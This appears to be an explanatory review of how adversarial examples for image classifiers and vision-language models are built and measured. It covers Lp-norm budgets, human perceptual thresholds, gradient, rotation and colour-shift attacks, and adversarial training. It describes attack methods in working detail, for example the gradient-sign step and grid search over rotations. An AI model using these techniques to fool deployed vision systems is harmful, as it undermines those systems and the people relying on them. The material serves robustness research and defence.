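# Lp distance and human perceptual similarity as measures of imperceptible change

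## What is an imperceptible change, and why measure it with Lp distance?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the answer a person would consider right. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "school bus". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph a gibbon, although the two versions look alike to a person.

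To test a model against such changes, researchers have to say which changes count. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda image with a picture of a gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be the right answer. Researchers set the limits in a threat model, a statement of what they assume about the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals (any wrong label, or one particular wrong label), knowledge (everything about the model, or only its answers) and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either untestable or trivial to refute.

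Human vision matters in defining the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may usually turn a picture x into any picture x′ whose distance from x is at most a fixed budget, ε (epsilon). Carlini and colleagues say this rule assumes that small changes, as measured by the chosen distance, don't change the picture's true class. The chosen distance is nearly always an Lp distance.

### The distances

A computer stores a colour picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets so often appear as fractions such as 8/255. If x is the original list and x′ the altered one, each with n values, the Lp distance between them is

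Lp(x, x′) = ( |x₁ − x′₁|^p + |x₂ − x′₂|^p + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|^p )^(1/p)

The larger p is, the more the biggest differences outweigh the small ones. Three members of the family dominate the literature:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ. The formula breaks down at p = 0, so this is a convention. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values have changed.
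- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, √( (x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)² ).
- L∞ is the largest single difference, max( |x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ| ). An L∞ budget caps how far each value may move and puts no cap on how many values move.

One change to a 299 by 299 picture moves every colour value by 8/255, raising low values and lowering high ones so that they all stay within the permitted range. Another change turns a single black pixel white, which moves three values by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

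| Change | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 89,401 | about 16.2 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | about 1.7 | 1 |

The L2 distances are 8/255 × √268,203 for the first change and √3 for the second. The first change is more than nine times as large as the second by L2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first by L∞. When a change moves s values by the same amount a, its Lp distance is a × s^(1/p), so the order flips at p of roughly 3.3. The choice of p therefore determines which changes an attacker may make. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second, while an L2 budget of 2 allows only the second. Lp distance doesn't depend on position, so the white pixel adds the same amount in a corner of the picture as in the middle of the panda's face.

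### Attacks and adversarial training inside a budget

A budget turns the attack into a search: among all pictures within ε of the original, find the one on which the model does worst. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each value in the picture, the direction (up or down) that makes the loss grow, and the method moves every value by ε in that direction:

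x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct label. Each change is tiny, but there are many of them, and they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the size of the image while the L∞ distance stays at ε. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits with ε = 0.25.

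Adversarial training is the corresponding defence: train the model on the worst altered inputs found within the threat model. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered digits during training and brought that 89.4% error down to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its general form, a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

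minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes δ. In the experiments, it contained every change with an L∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The attack used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the picture back inside the allowed set after each one.

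They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2% of the test pictures correctly. After adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, it correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack (its robust accuracy). The robust accuracy is an upper limit, because computing the true worst case is usually infeasible and a better attack can only lower the score. Adversarial training and its variants remain the most widely used defences, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026).

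The contents of S matter a good deal because the training pushes the model to keep one answer across the whole set and exerts no direct pressure on anything outside it. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity. They chose the L∞ rule because others had recently studied it as a natural one, and added that more comprehensive notions of similarity were an important direction for research. Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that a budget is too large. They pointed to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but with any budget above 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no person or model can label.

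### Where the convention came from

The first work on adversarial examples in image networks, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, measured change with L2 distance and set no fixed limit on it. As Carlini and Wagner recount, Szegedy's team looked for the nearest picture that produced a chosen wrong label. They minimised c × (L2 distance)² plus the loss for that label, and adjusted the constant c to make the distance as small as they could. On some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, the eye could not tell the results from the originals.

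Goodfellow and colleagues moved to L∞, arguing that an 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value moves by less than that. This argument depends on cameras and file formats rather than human vision, and it covers only minute changes. For MNIST, where they used 0.25, they argued instead that the digits are almost pure ink or no ink and that people can read the altered ones without difficulty. That is true, but a shift of a quarter of the range is easy to see, even though the digit remains the same.

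Computer-vision researchers often used the Euclidean distance between a neural network's internal features to approximate perceptual distance. Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that adversarial examples exposed a flaw in this practice, because a network could assign two pictures with no measurable perceptual difference to entirely different classes.

Carlini and Wagner did much to make L0, L2 and L∞ the standard distance metrics. They built an attack for each and broke defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time, and Carlini and Wagner proposed them as a benchmark for later defences. They rely on previous work for the view, stated in their threat model, that Lp norms are reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance, but they also write that no distance metric measures human similarity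 perfectly. They decline to say which metric is best and leave building a better one to future research. They used these three because most existing work had already picked one of them.

Later researchers often did the same. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) begins its definition of an adversarial example with the words "visually indistinguishable". It says this phrase is hard to define rigorously, so it uses L∞ distance as the most popular alternative, while acknowledging that Lp distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity. The same year, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) inferred one common set of rules from well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it by up to ε in some Lp norm.

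In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in their attacks. Each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. About 20% of them assumed, without offering evidence, that the norms match human perception, half used the norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The sample is small, but by this count none of these widely cited papers based its choice on evidence about what people see. Sen and colleagues then collected such evidence in a behavioural experiment.

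The norms are still standard in 2026. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes their use as widespread and their relation to human perception as "not straightforward". Researchers now tend to be more careful about claiming invisibility, and some ask people whether they can see the changes. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts inspected physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which noise levels counted as imperceptible, choosing 16/255 for L∞. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used half that budget, 8/255, for its attack, but explicitly does not claim invisibility because a minority of the pictures look altered on close inspection. The two studies used different pictures and different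 displays, which may explain the disagreement. A budget chosen in one setting therefore does not guarantee that changes will be invisible in another.

Even within one setting, changes with the same budget can differ in how visible they are. In a user study for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a budget of 16/255. The experimenters told them that exactly half were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. Random guessing would have picked about half of each method's pictures. Participants picked 84% of the pictures made with one method and only about 30% of those made with each of two others.

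### Two meanings of "the same to a person"

The word "imperceptible" causes some confusion because it covers two standards, which Gilmer and colleagues separated in a list of five situations an attacker might face. An indistinguishable change is one that a person comparing the two pictures cannot detect. A label-preserving change may well be visible, but it does not alter what a person says the picture shows. (Gilmer and colleagues use the term "content-preserving", which is slightly stricter because a picture of a particular person must clearly remain a picture of that person.) According to *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of research on adversarial examples, most work historically fell under these two headings.

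An indistinguishable change is also label-preserving, since a person who cannot tell two pictures apart has no basis for labelling them differently. But label-preserving changes are often noticeable. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past an automated copyright filter. The streamer can crop the video or refilm it from a television screen. Viewers notice the change but do not care, because they can still follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be strictly undetectable, and found no compelling example. They say an attacker may benefit from subtlety but can usually manage without it.

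The usual argument for the stricter standard involves a human inspector, someone who screens inputs before they reach the classifier and would stop anything suspicious. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, answers that a system running at scale has no such person, and that someone checking every face by hand would defeat the purpose of automated face verification. He would define adversarial examples by label instead. Let f(x) be the model's label and g(x) the true one, as an expert would give it. Then x′ is an adversarial example of x when

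g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

with no distance in the definition at all. Borji holds that this takes in the distance-based definition as a special case. That is so only if every picture within the budget keeps its true label, which is the assumption that Carlini and colleagues identified underneath the whole convention.

Both standards depend on who is looking and for how long. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, chose a budget of 32/255, large enough for people to notice on a screen but small enough that people with unlimited time still gave the picture its original label. They then showed such pictures to 38 volunteers for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to cut short further visual processing, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Under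 those conditions, the changes influenced the answers. A change that preserves the label for people with unlimited time may therefore not preserve it for people who see the picture only briefly. Gilmer and colleagues point out that indistinguishability also varies with the time available and with how motivated the observer is to find a difference.

Experimenters therefore have to choose what to ask people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had separate groups of people label the original and altered pictures, then compared the labels. Different labels prove that two pictures differ to people, but matching labels show only that they are probably similar. Sen and colleagues instead measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change along a given direction that an observer reports seeing. A distance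 could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Necessary and sufficient

Sharif and colleagues turned the doubts about Lp distance into two questions that experiments can answer. They asked whether a small distance is necessary for a picture to look the same as the original, and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if every picture that looks the same as the original lies within the budget, and sufficient if every picture within the budget looks the same as the original.

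If a small distance is not necessary for a change to be imperceptible, some pictures that people accept as unchanged lie outside the budget. An attack confined to the budget will never find these pictures, and adversarial training within the budget will not include them. If a small distance is not sufficient, some pictures inside the budget look different to people, perhaps different enough to need a new label. An attacker who relies on the budget may then produce a picture that people can tell was altered. The consequence is worse for a defender, because adversarial training will teach the model to keep the old label on a picture that people would now label differently.

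Sen and colleagues combine both conditions in one hypothesis. It states that, for some value of p, every picture has a threshold, and an ideal observer never sees a change below that threshold and always sees one at or above it. Lp distance can meet this standard more easily than the one used in ordinary practice, because the threshold can vary from picture to picture, whereas a budget such as 8/255 applies to a whole dataset.

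Either condition is easy to meet alone. With a budget below half of 1/255, an 8-bit file rounds the altered picture back to the original, so everything inside the budget looks the same. An L∞ budget of 1 includes every possible picture, and therefore all those that look the same. Meeting both conditions with one number is harder. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that adjusting ε could do it, because the pictures at exactly one distance from an original include some that are obviously different and others that an observer needs a long time to tell apart from it.

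## Why do small rotations and shifts have large Lp distances?

Lp distance compares values at matching positions without relating them to neighbouring values. If an object moves one pixel to the right, many positions hold a different part of it, and Lp distance counts each difference as it would if the content had been replaced. People see the same object in a slightly different place. Rotations and shifts are therefore the usual evidence that two pictures can look alike without having a small Lp distance.

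### Shifting stripes by one pixel

The extreme case is a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Suppose it is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the pattern moves one pixel sideways. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black, so all 3,072 values change by 1. The L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is √3,072, or 55.43, which are the largest possible distances between two pictures of this size. A plain grey picture is only half as far from the original, at an L2 distance of 27.7. If the pattern moves one more pixel, the stripes line up again and the distance falls back to zero. A person comparing the original with the first shifted version sees the same fine stripes, although someone checking the border could notice that the leftmost stripe has changed colour.

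Photographs are smoother than this, but the same arithmetic applies. After a one-pixel shift, each position holds the value that its neighbour had before. Leaving the border aside, the L∞ distance equals the largest difference between two neighbouring pixels along the direction of the shift, so one sharp edge anywhere in the picture is enough to exceed a budget of 8/255. Software can also shift a picture by a fraction t of a pixel by blending neighbours in proportion, which gives a distance of t times that largest difference. In a picture with an edge between pure black and pure white, a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 1/32 of a pixel. A picture of a cloudless sky can shift a long way and stay within the budget, because the distance depends on the fine contrast in the picture as well as on how far the content has moved.

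Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 photographs after a rotation and shift that led a network to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87. Two pictures are too few to give an average, but both are far outside an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74 in a picture of this size, about a ninth of 15.83. Raising the budget enough to include these pictures would not help, because an L∞ budget of 0.87 also lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey.

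### Searching for the worst rotation

The two photographs came from an experiment by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, who wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do with rotations and shifts alone. Their attack has three adjustable numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the picture at (0, 0), the pixel at (u, v) moves to

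u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

When a new position falls between pixels, the software blends the four nearest pixels. It fills any empty area with black. The attacker may rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. The maximum shift is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Engstrom and colleagues chose these limits to keep the altered pictures visually similar to the originals. They illustrated the similarity with sample pictures but did not test it on observers.

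They compared three ways of finding a harmful combination:

- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps, each in the direction that raises the model's loss.
- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, 775 in all. A picture counts as correctly classified only if no combination fools the model.
- Worst-of-k tries k random combinations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

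The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random combination | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps on the angle and shift reduced accuracy about as much as a single random choice. This is surprising because gradient search reliably finds changes close to the worst possible within an Lp budget. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only climbs will stop at whichever peak is nearest. On MNIST there are also large flat regions with no slope to follow. The angles that fool a network don't form one continuous range, so a network may mislabel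 a picture at one angle and get it right at a larger one.

Grid search doesn't depend on gradients, and it is feasible here because the attacker has only three numbers to choose. Trying just two settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 2^3,072 attempts. Grid search and worst-of-k also need only the model's outputs. Trying ten random choices per picture was enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%.

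Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the networks failed because part of the object had left the frame. They put the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that no content was lost, and trained networks on these padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping was not the cause.

### Training against rotations

Adversarial training within an L∞ budget gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 6.0% accuracy under grid search, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network kept only 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. With shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.1%, while the ordinary network still labelled 89.8% of digits correctly. When Engstrom and colleagues combined L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was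 roughly the sum of the separate losses. They concluded that robustness to one kind of change is largely independent of robustness to the other.

Randomly rotating and shifting the training pictures nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a good deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by less than three points and lowered clean accuracy by about ten. Engstrom and colleagues then adapted adversarial training to the new threat model. For every training picture, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. They also tried having the model label several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input and using the most frequent label as its prediction.

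The next table gives accuracy (%) under grid search. The last three rows show accuracy for the better of two training ranges, one equal to the attacker's limits and one slightly wider.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 97.0 | 61.7 | 33.9 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.9 | 71.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10 training with voting | 98.5 | 81.5 | 56.5 |

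On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training left clean accuracy unchanged at 76%. The remaining gap of about 20 points is large for changes as ordinary as a tilted camera. Part of the gain also depended on how the corners of rotated images were filled. CIFAR-10 networks trained on rotated images with black corners lost about 20 points when the corners held mirrored content instead. Researchers have had to develop separate methods to certify robustness to rotation, which means guaranteeing it rather than measuring it.

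### Bending a picture smoothly

Unlike a rotation, which moves all the pixels by one rule, the StAdv attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets each pixel move separately. It gives every pixel in the new picture a small offset (Δu, Δv) to a point in the original, then blends the four pixels nearest that point to get the new pixel's colour. The attack adjusts the offsets by gradient search until the model gives the label the attacker wants.

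Xiao and colleagues could not limit the attack with an Lp budget, because even a one-pixel shift of the whole picture can have a large Lp distance. Instead they penalised unevenness. The search minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow, with τ = 0.05

where L_adv falls as the model moves towards the chosen label, and L_flow adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q,

√( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

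StAdv's penalty is small when neighbouring pixels move together, so the picture bends smoothly instead of tearing, but the penalty doesn't limit how far pixels move. Shifting the whole picture sideways adds no penalty because every pixel moves by the same amount, while rotating it by θ adds 2·sin(θ/2) for each pair of neighbours, or about 0.52 at 30 degrees. StAdv therefore corrects the problem shown by the stripes, but it has no threshold like ε above which a change counts as too large. In practice, the attack mostly made small local bends, concentrated around the edges of the main object.

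StAdv succeeded on more than 98% of attempts against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Against MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L∞ changes, it succeeded 28% to 50% of the time. Two pixel-changing attacks, kept within the L∞ limits used in that training, succeeded at most 23% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 online participants an original picture and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 judgements, participants chose the altered picture 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This is good evidence that the altered pictures look natural, but weaker evidence that people can't tell them from the originals, because a participant might see that a wheel has bent slightly and still find both versions equally realistic.

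### Rotations too small to see

Engstrom and colleagues showed that an Lp budget excludes many changes that preserve an image's label, such as tilting a picture of a dog. But anyone would notice a 30-degree rotation, so someone who cares only about indistinguishable changes could reply that the budget is right to exclude it. The paper's accuracy figures cover the full 30-degree range and do not separate out the rotations of a few degrees that an observer might miss.

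The reply fails if Lp distance also excludes rotations that people can't see. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how large a rotation or shift must be for people to see it. They showed observers an original photograph and a transformed copy, and asked them to pick the copy. Guessing gives 50% correct, and the researchers set the threshold of visibility at 75%. For natural photographs, the threshold was 3.6 ± 1.5 degrees for rotations and 0.23 ± 0.10 degrees of visual angle for shifts. On a screen 60 centimetres away, a shift of 0.23 degrees is about 2.4 millimetres, or nine pixels on a monitor with 96 pixels to the inch.

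They then estimated the same thresholds using a pixel-by-pixel distance, root mean square error, which is L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values. From a database of pictures with many kinds of digital distortion, they estimated how large this error must be for people to notice a distortion. ImageNet photographs reached that error after a rotation of 0.19 degrees, or a shift of 0.036 degrees of visual angle. A budget set at the point where ordinary distortions become visible would exclude rotations about 19 times smaller than the smallest people notice, and shifts about six times smaller. The error ranges are wide, but even at their least favourable ends the factor for rotation is above seven. LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal activations, did no better, reaching its threshold after a rotation of about 0.15 degrees.

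The gap is narrower in small pictures because a rotation moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-by-pixel threshold was 1.1 degrees. A 3.6-degree rotation moves the corners of a 32-pixel picture by about 1.4 pixels and those of a 224-pixel picture by about 10, far enough that most of the fine detail no longer lines up with the original.

These thresholds depend on the task. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues cite an older experiment with artificial patterns in which people detected shifts of 0.024 degrees, a tenth of the figure for photographs. They attribute the difference to conditions that favoured very fine judgements of position. The rotation threshold for the artificial patterns was 3 degrees, close to their own result. The evidence that Lp distance excludes invisible changes is therefore stronger for rotations than for shifts, because a careful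 observer with a good reference mark might detect much smaller shifts.

### What one-pixel shifts do to models

The best evidence on whether such invisible changes also fool models concerns shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a fixed one-pixel shift without searching for a harmful direction. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, the shift changed the network's top answer for up to 30% of the photographs. When they shifted an ordinary crop by one pixel, the answer changed for roughly 5% to 14%, depending on the network.

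Azulay and Weiss's explanation is that most image networks save computation by repeatedly discarding positions, for instance by keeping every second one. If a network kept every second column of the striped picture, it would be left with solid black or solid white, and shifting the picture by one pixel would switch between them. The same thing happens inside a network when a detector responds only at a feature's exact position. The network keeps that response if the feature falls on a column it keeps and loses it otherwise. Signal-processing engineers avoid this effect, called aliasing, by blurring a signal before discarding parts of it. Azulay and Weiss also found that random shifts during training don't fix the problem, because networks learn to ignore shifts only for pictures that closely resemble typical training pictures.

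Larger training sets have reduced the effect but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a 224-pixel crop within a slightly larger photograph, as if a camera had turned very slightly. For DINOv2, a model trained on a huge collection of images, a one-pixel move could change the label of about 6.5% of photographs, and a move of up to nine pixels could change the label of about 16%. For open-CLIP, the figures were about 15% and 35%. The internal representation was less stable than the label. When Shifman and Weiss used it to retrieve the most similar picture from 1,300 of the same class, a one-pixel move could change the picture retrieved in about 40% of cases.

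Both studies led to repairs. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop of the input by a fixed rule and give the model only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the model receives the same pixels. For DINOv2, this cut the share of labels that a one-pixel shift could change to 1.3%, but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, instead rebuilt a vision transformer, a common type of image network, so that it blurs before thinning throughout. They tested shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, with content that left one side re-entering on the other. Under the worst such shift, the original network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the rebuilt network's fell from 81.8% to 81.3%. Training the rebuilt network took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

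### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are similarly unstable. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) describes a picture of butterflies for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer from "yes" to "no" after a two-pixel shift. It also reports tests of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models since replaced by newer ones, on 560 pictures. At least one sideways shift of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures and Gemini's for 17%. A 30-degree rotation in one direction or the other changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% and Gemini's for 16%.

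Some of those changed answers may be legitimate, because rotating a picture can change the right answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?" In a further experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues separated such questions from those that rotation should not affect, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

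A changed answer can also be a correction. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of shifts and 12.2% of rotations changed the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. But shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Only right answers that turn wrong fit the definition of an adversarial example. Shifts turned about 4% of the right answers wrong, and rotations about 9%. These are averages over a fixed set of alterations, and an attacker who can choose among them will succeed more often.

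The weakness seems to lie partly outside these models' image encoders. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, a 2026 study, compared the internal features of several widely used encoders before and after the picture was rotated.

The features stayed highly similar for rotations of up to about 30 degrees. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* nevertheless found that complete vision-language models often failed to recognise a rotated copy as the same picture, although they almost never mistook a different picture for a copy.

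Larger models do not always give more consistent answers when a picture is altered. Wani and colleagues tested shifts, rotations, rescaling and text pasted over the picture, and counted the pictures for which at least one alteration changed the model's answer. Between the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, but the share of affected pictures also rose, from 37.6% to 47.6%. Between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, accuracy rose from 47% to 53% and the share of affected pictures rose from 47% to 67%.

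## Can colours change a lot without people noticing?

Lp distance counts a step of 20/255 the same whichever of a pixel's red, green and blue values changes and whatever colour the pixel had before, but people notice only some of these steps. Several attacks exploit this by changing only the colours of objects, often by far more than an Lp budget would allow. Their inventors usually describe the results as natural-looking or imperceptible, and those two claims need different evidence.

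### Equal steps in RGB are unequal to the eye

A screen's green light contributes most to how bright a colour looks, and its blue light contributes least. The usual formula for luminance, a measure of brightness that allows for the eye's sensitivity, multiplies the green light by 0.715, the red by 0.213 and the blue by 0.072. A screen converts the values in an image file to light along a curve, so raising a value from 200 to 220 adds far more light than raising it from 0 to 20.

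CIELAB is a colour space, a system of coordinates for colours, in which equal distances are meant to look equally different. Software first converts the red, green and blue values to three amounts of light, X, Y and Z, where Y is luminance. It divides each amount by its value for white and applies a function f, which is a cube root except for very dark colours. The coordinates are then

L* = 116 · f(Y) − 16

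a* = 500 · (f(X) − f(Y))

b* = 200 · (f(Y) − f(Z))

In CIELAB, L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. A related space, CIELUV, has the same lightness scale but different colour coordinates.

The straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB is a fair guide to how different they look, but it exaggerates differences between vivid colours. The CIEDE2000 formula corrects this by splitting the difference into lightness (ΔL), colourfulness or chroma (ΔC) and hue (ΔH):

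ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) )

The three S terms shrink a difference where the eye is less sensitive to it. For example, S_C grows with chroma, so the same step counts for less between two vivid reds than between two greys. The R term mainly corrects differences between blues. As a rule of thumb, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats a difference below 1 as imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance.

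Suppose a pixel is pure blue, with red, green and blue values of 0, 0 and 255. We could raise either its red value or its green value by 51, a fifth of the range. The two changes are the same size under every Lp distance because each alters a single value by the same amount.

| Change to pure blue | RGB distance | CIELAB distance | CIEDE2000 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red value rises by 51 | 0.2 | 3.04 | 1.56 |
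| Green value rises by 51 | 0.2 | 17.23 | 5.41 |

The green step raises luminance by about 33% and the red step by about 10%. By the rule of thumb, a person would see the green step at a glance but would have to look closely to see the red one. Raising the red value by 38 instead of 51 gives a CIEDE2000 difference of 0.92, which should be invisible even though the step is almost five times a budget of 8/255.

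CIEDE2000 is harder to use in an attack than CIELAB distance. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that CIEDE2000 does not correspond to an Lp distance in any colour space, and uses plain CIELAB distance to reduce computation.

HSV is a simpler colour space that describes a colour by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). It is convenient for editing colours, but value is a poor measure of brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum value, although their CIELAB lightnesses are about 97 and 32.

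### Shifting the hue of the whole picture

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) based the first of these attacks on the HSV colour space. They started from shape bias, a finding in psychology that people naming an unfamiliar object give more weight to its shape than to properties such as size or texture. People should therefore still see a recoloured car as a car. Their attack had no limit on distance and only had to make the model give a wrong answer while a person still saw the same object.

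Changing each pixel's hue at random would cover the picture in visible noise, so the attack shifts all the pixels together by two numbers:

H′ = (H + δ_H), wrapping around the colour wheel

S′ = (S + δ_S), cut off at 0 and 1

V′ = V

The attack makes up to 1,000 random attempts and stops at the first that fools the model. Each attempt can shift the hue by any amount. Very large saturation shifts make a picture grey or garish, so the limit on the saturation shift starts at zero and rises with each attempt.

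On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt, which changes only the hue, fooled the network on more than 14% of pictures. The accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained within an L∞ budget of 8/255 fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. As with rotations, the attacker has so few numbers to choose that random guessing is enough.

Training on randomly colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran expected such a network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change, because it had learned to ignore colour shifts but not necessarily to recognise objects by shape.

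They wrote that "the perturbation is not visible", and explained that they meant the picture looked smooth and natural. But a picture can look smooth and natural and still differ visibly from the original. Someone who sees a purple frog next to the original green one will notice the change immediately.

### One colour function for every pixel

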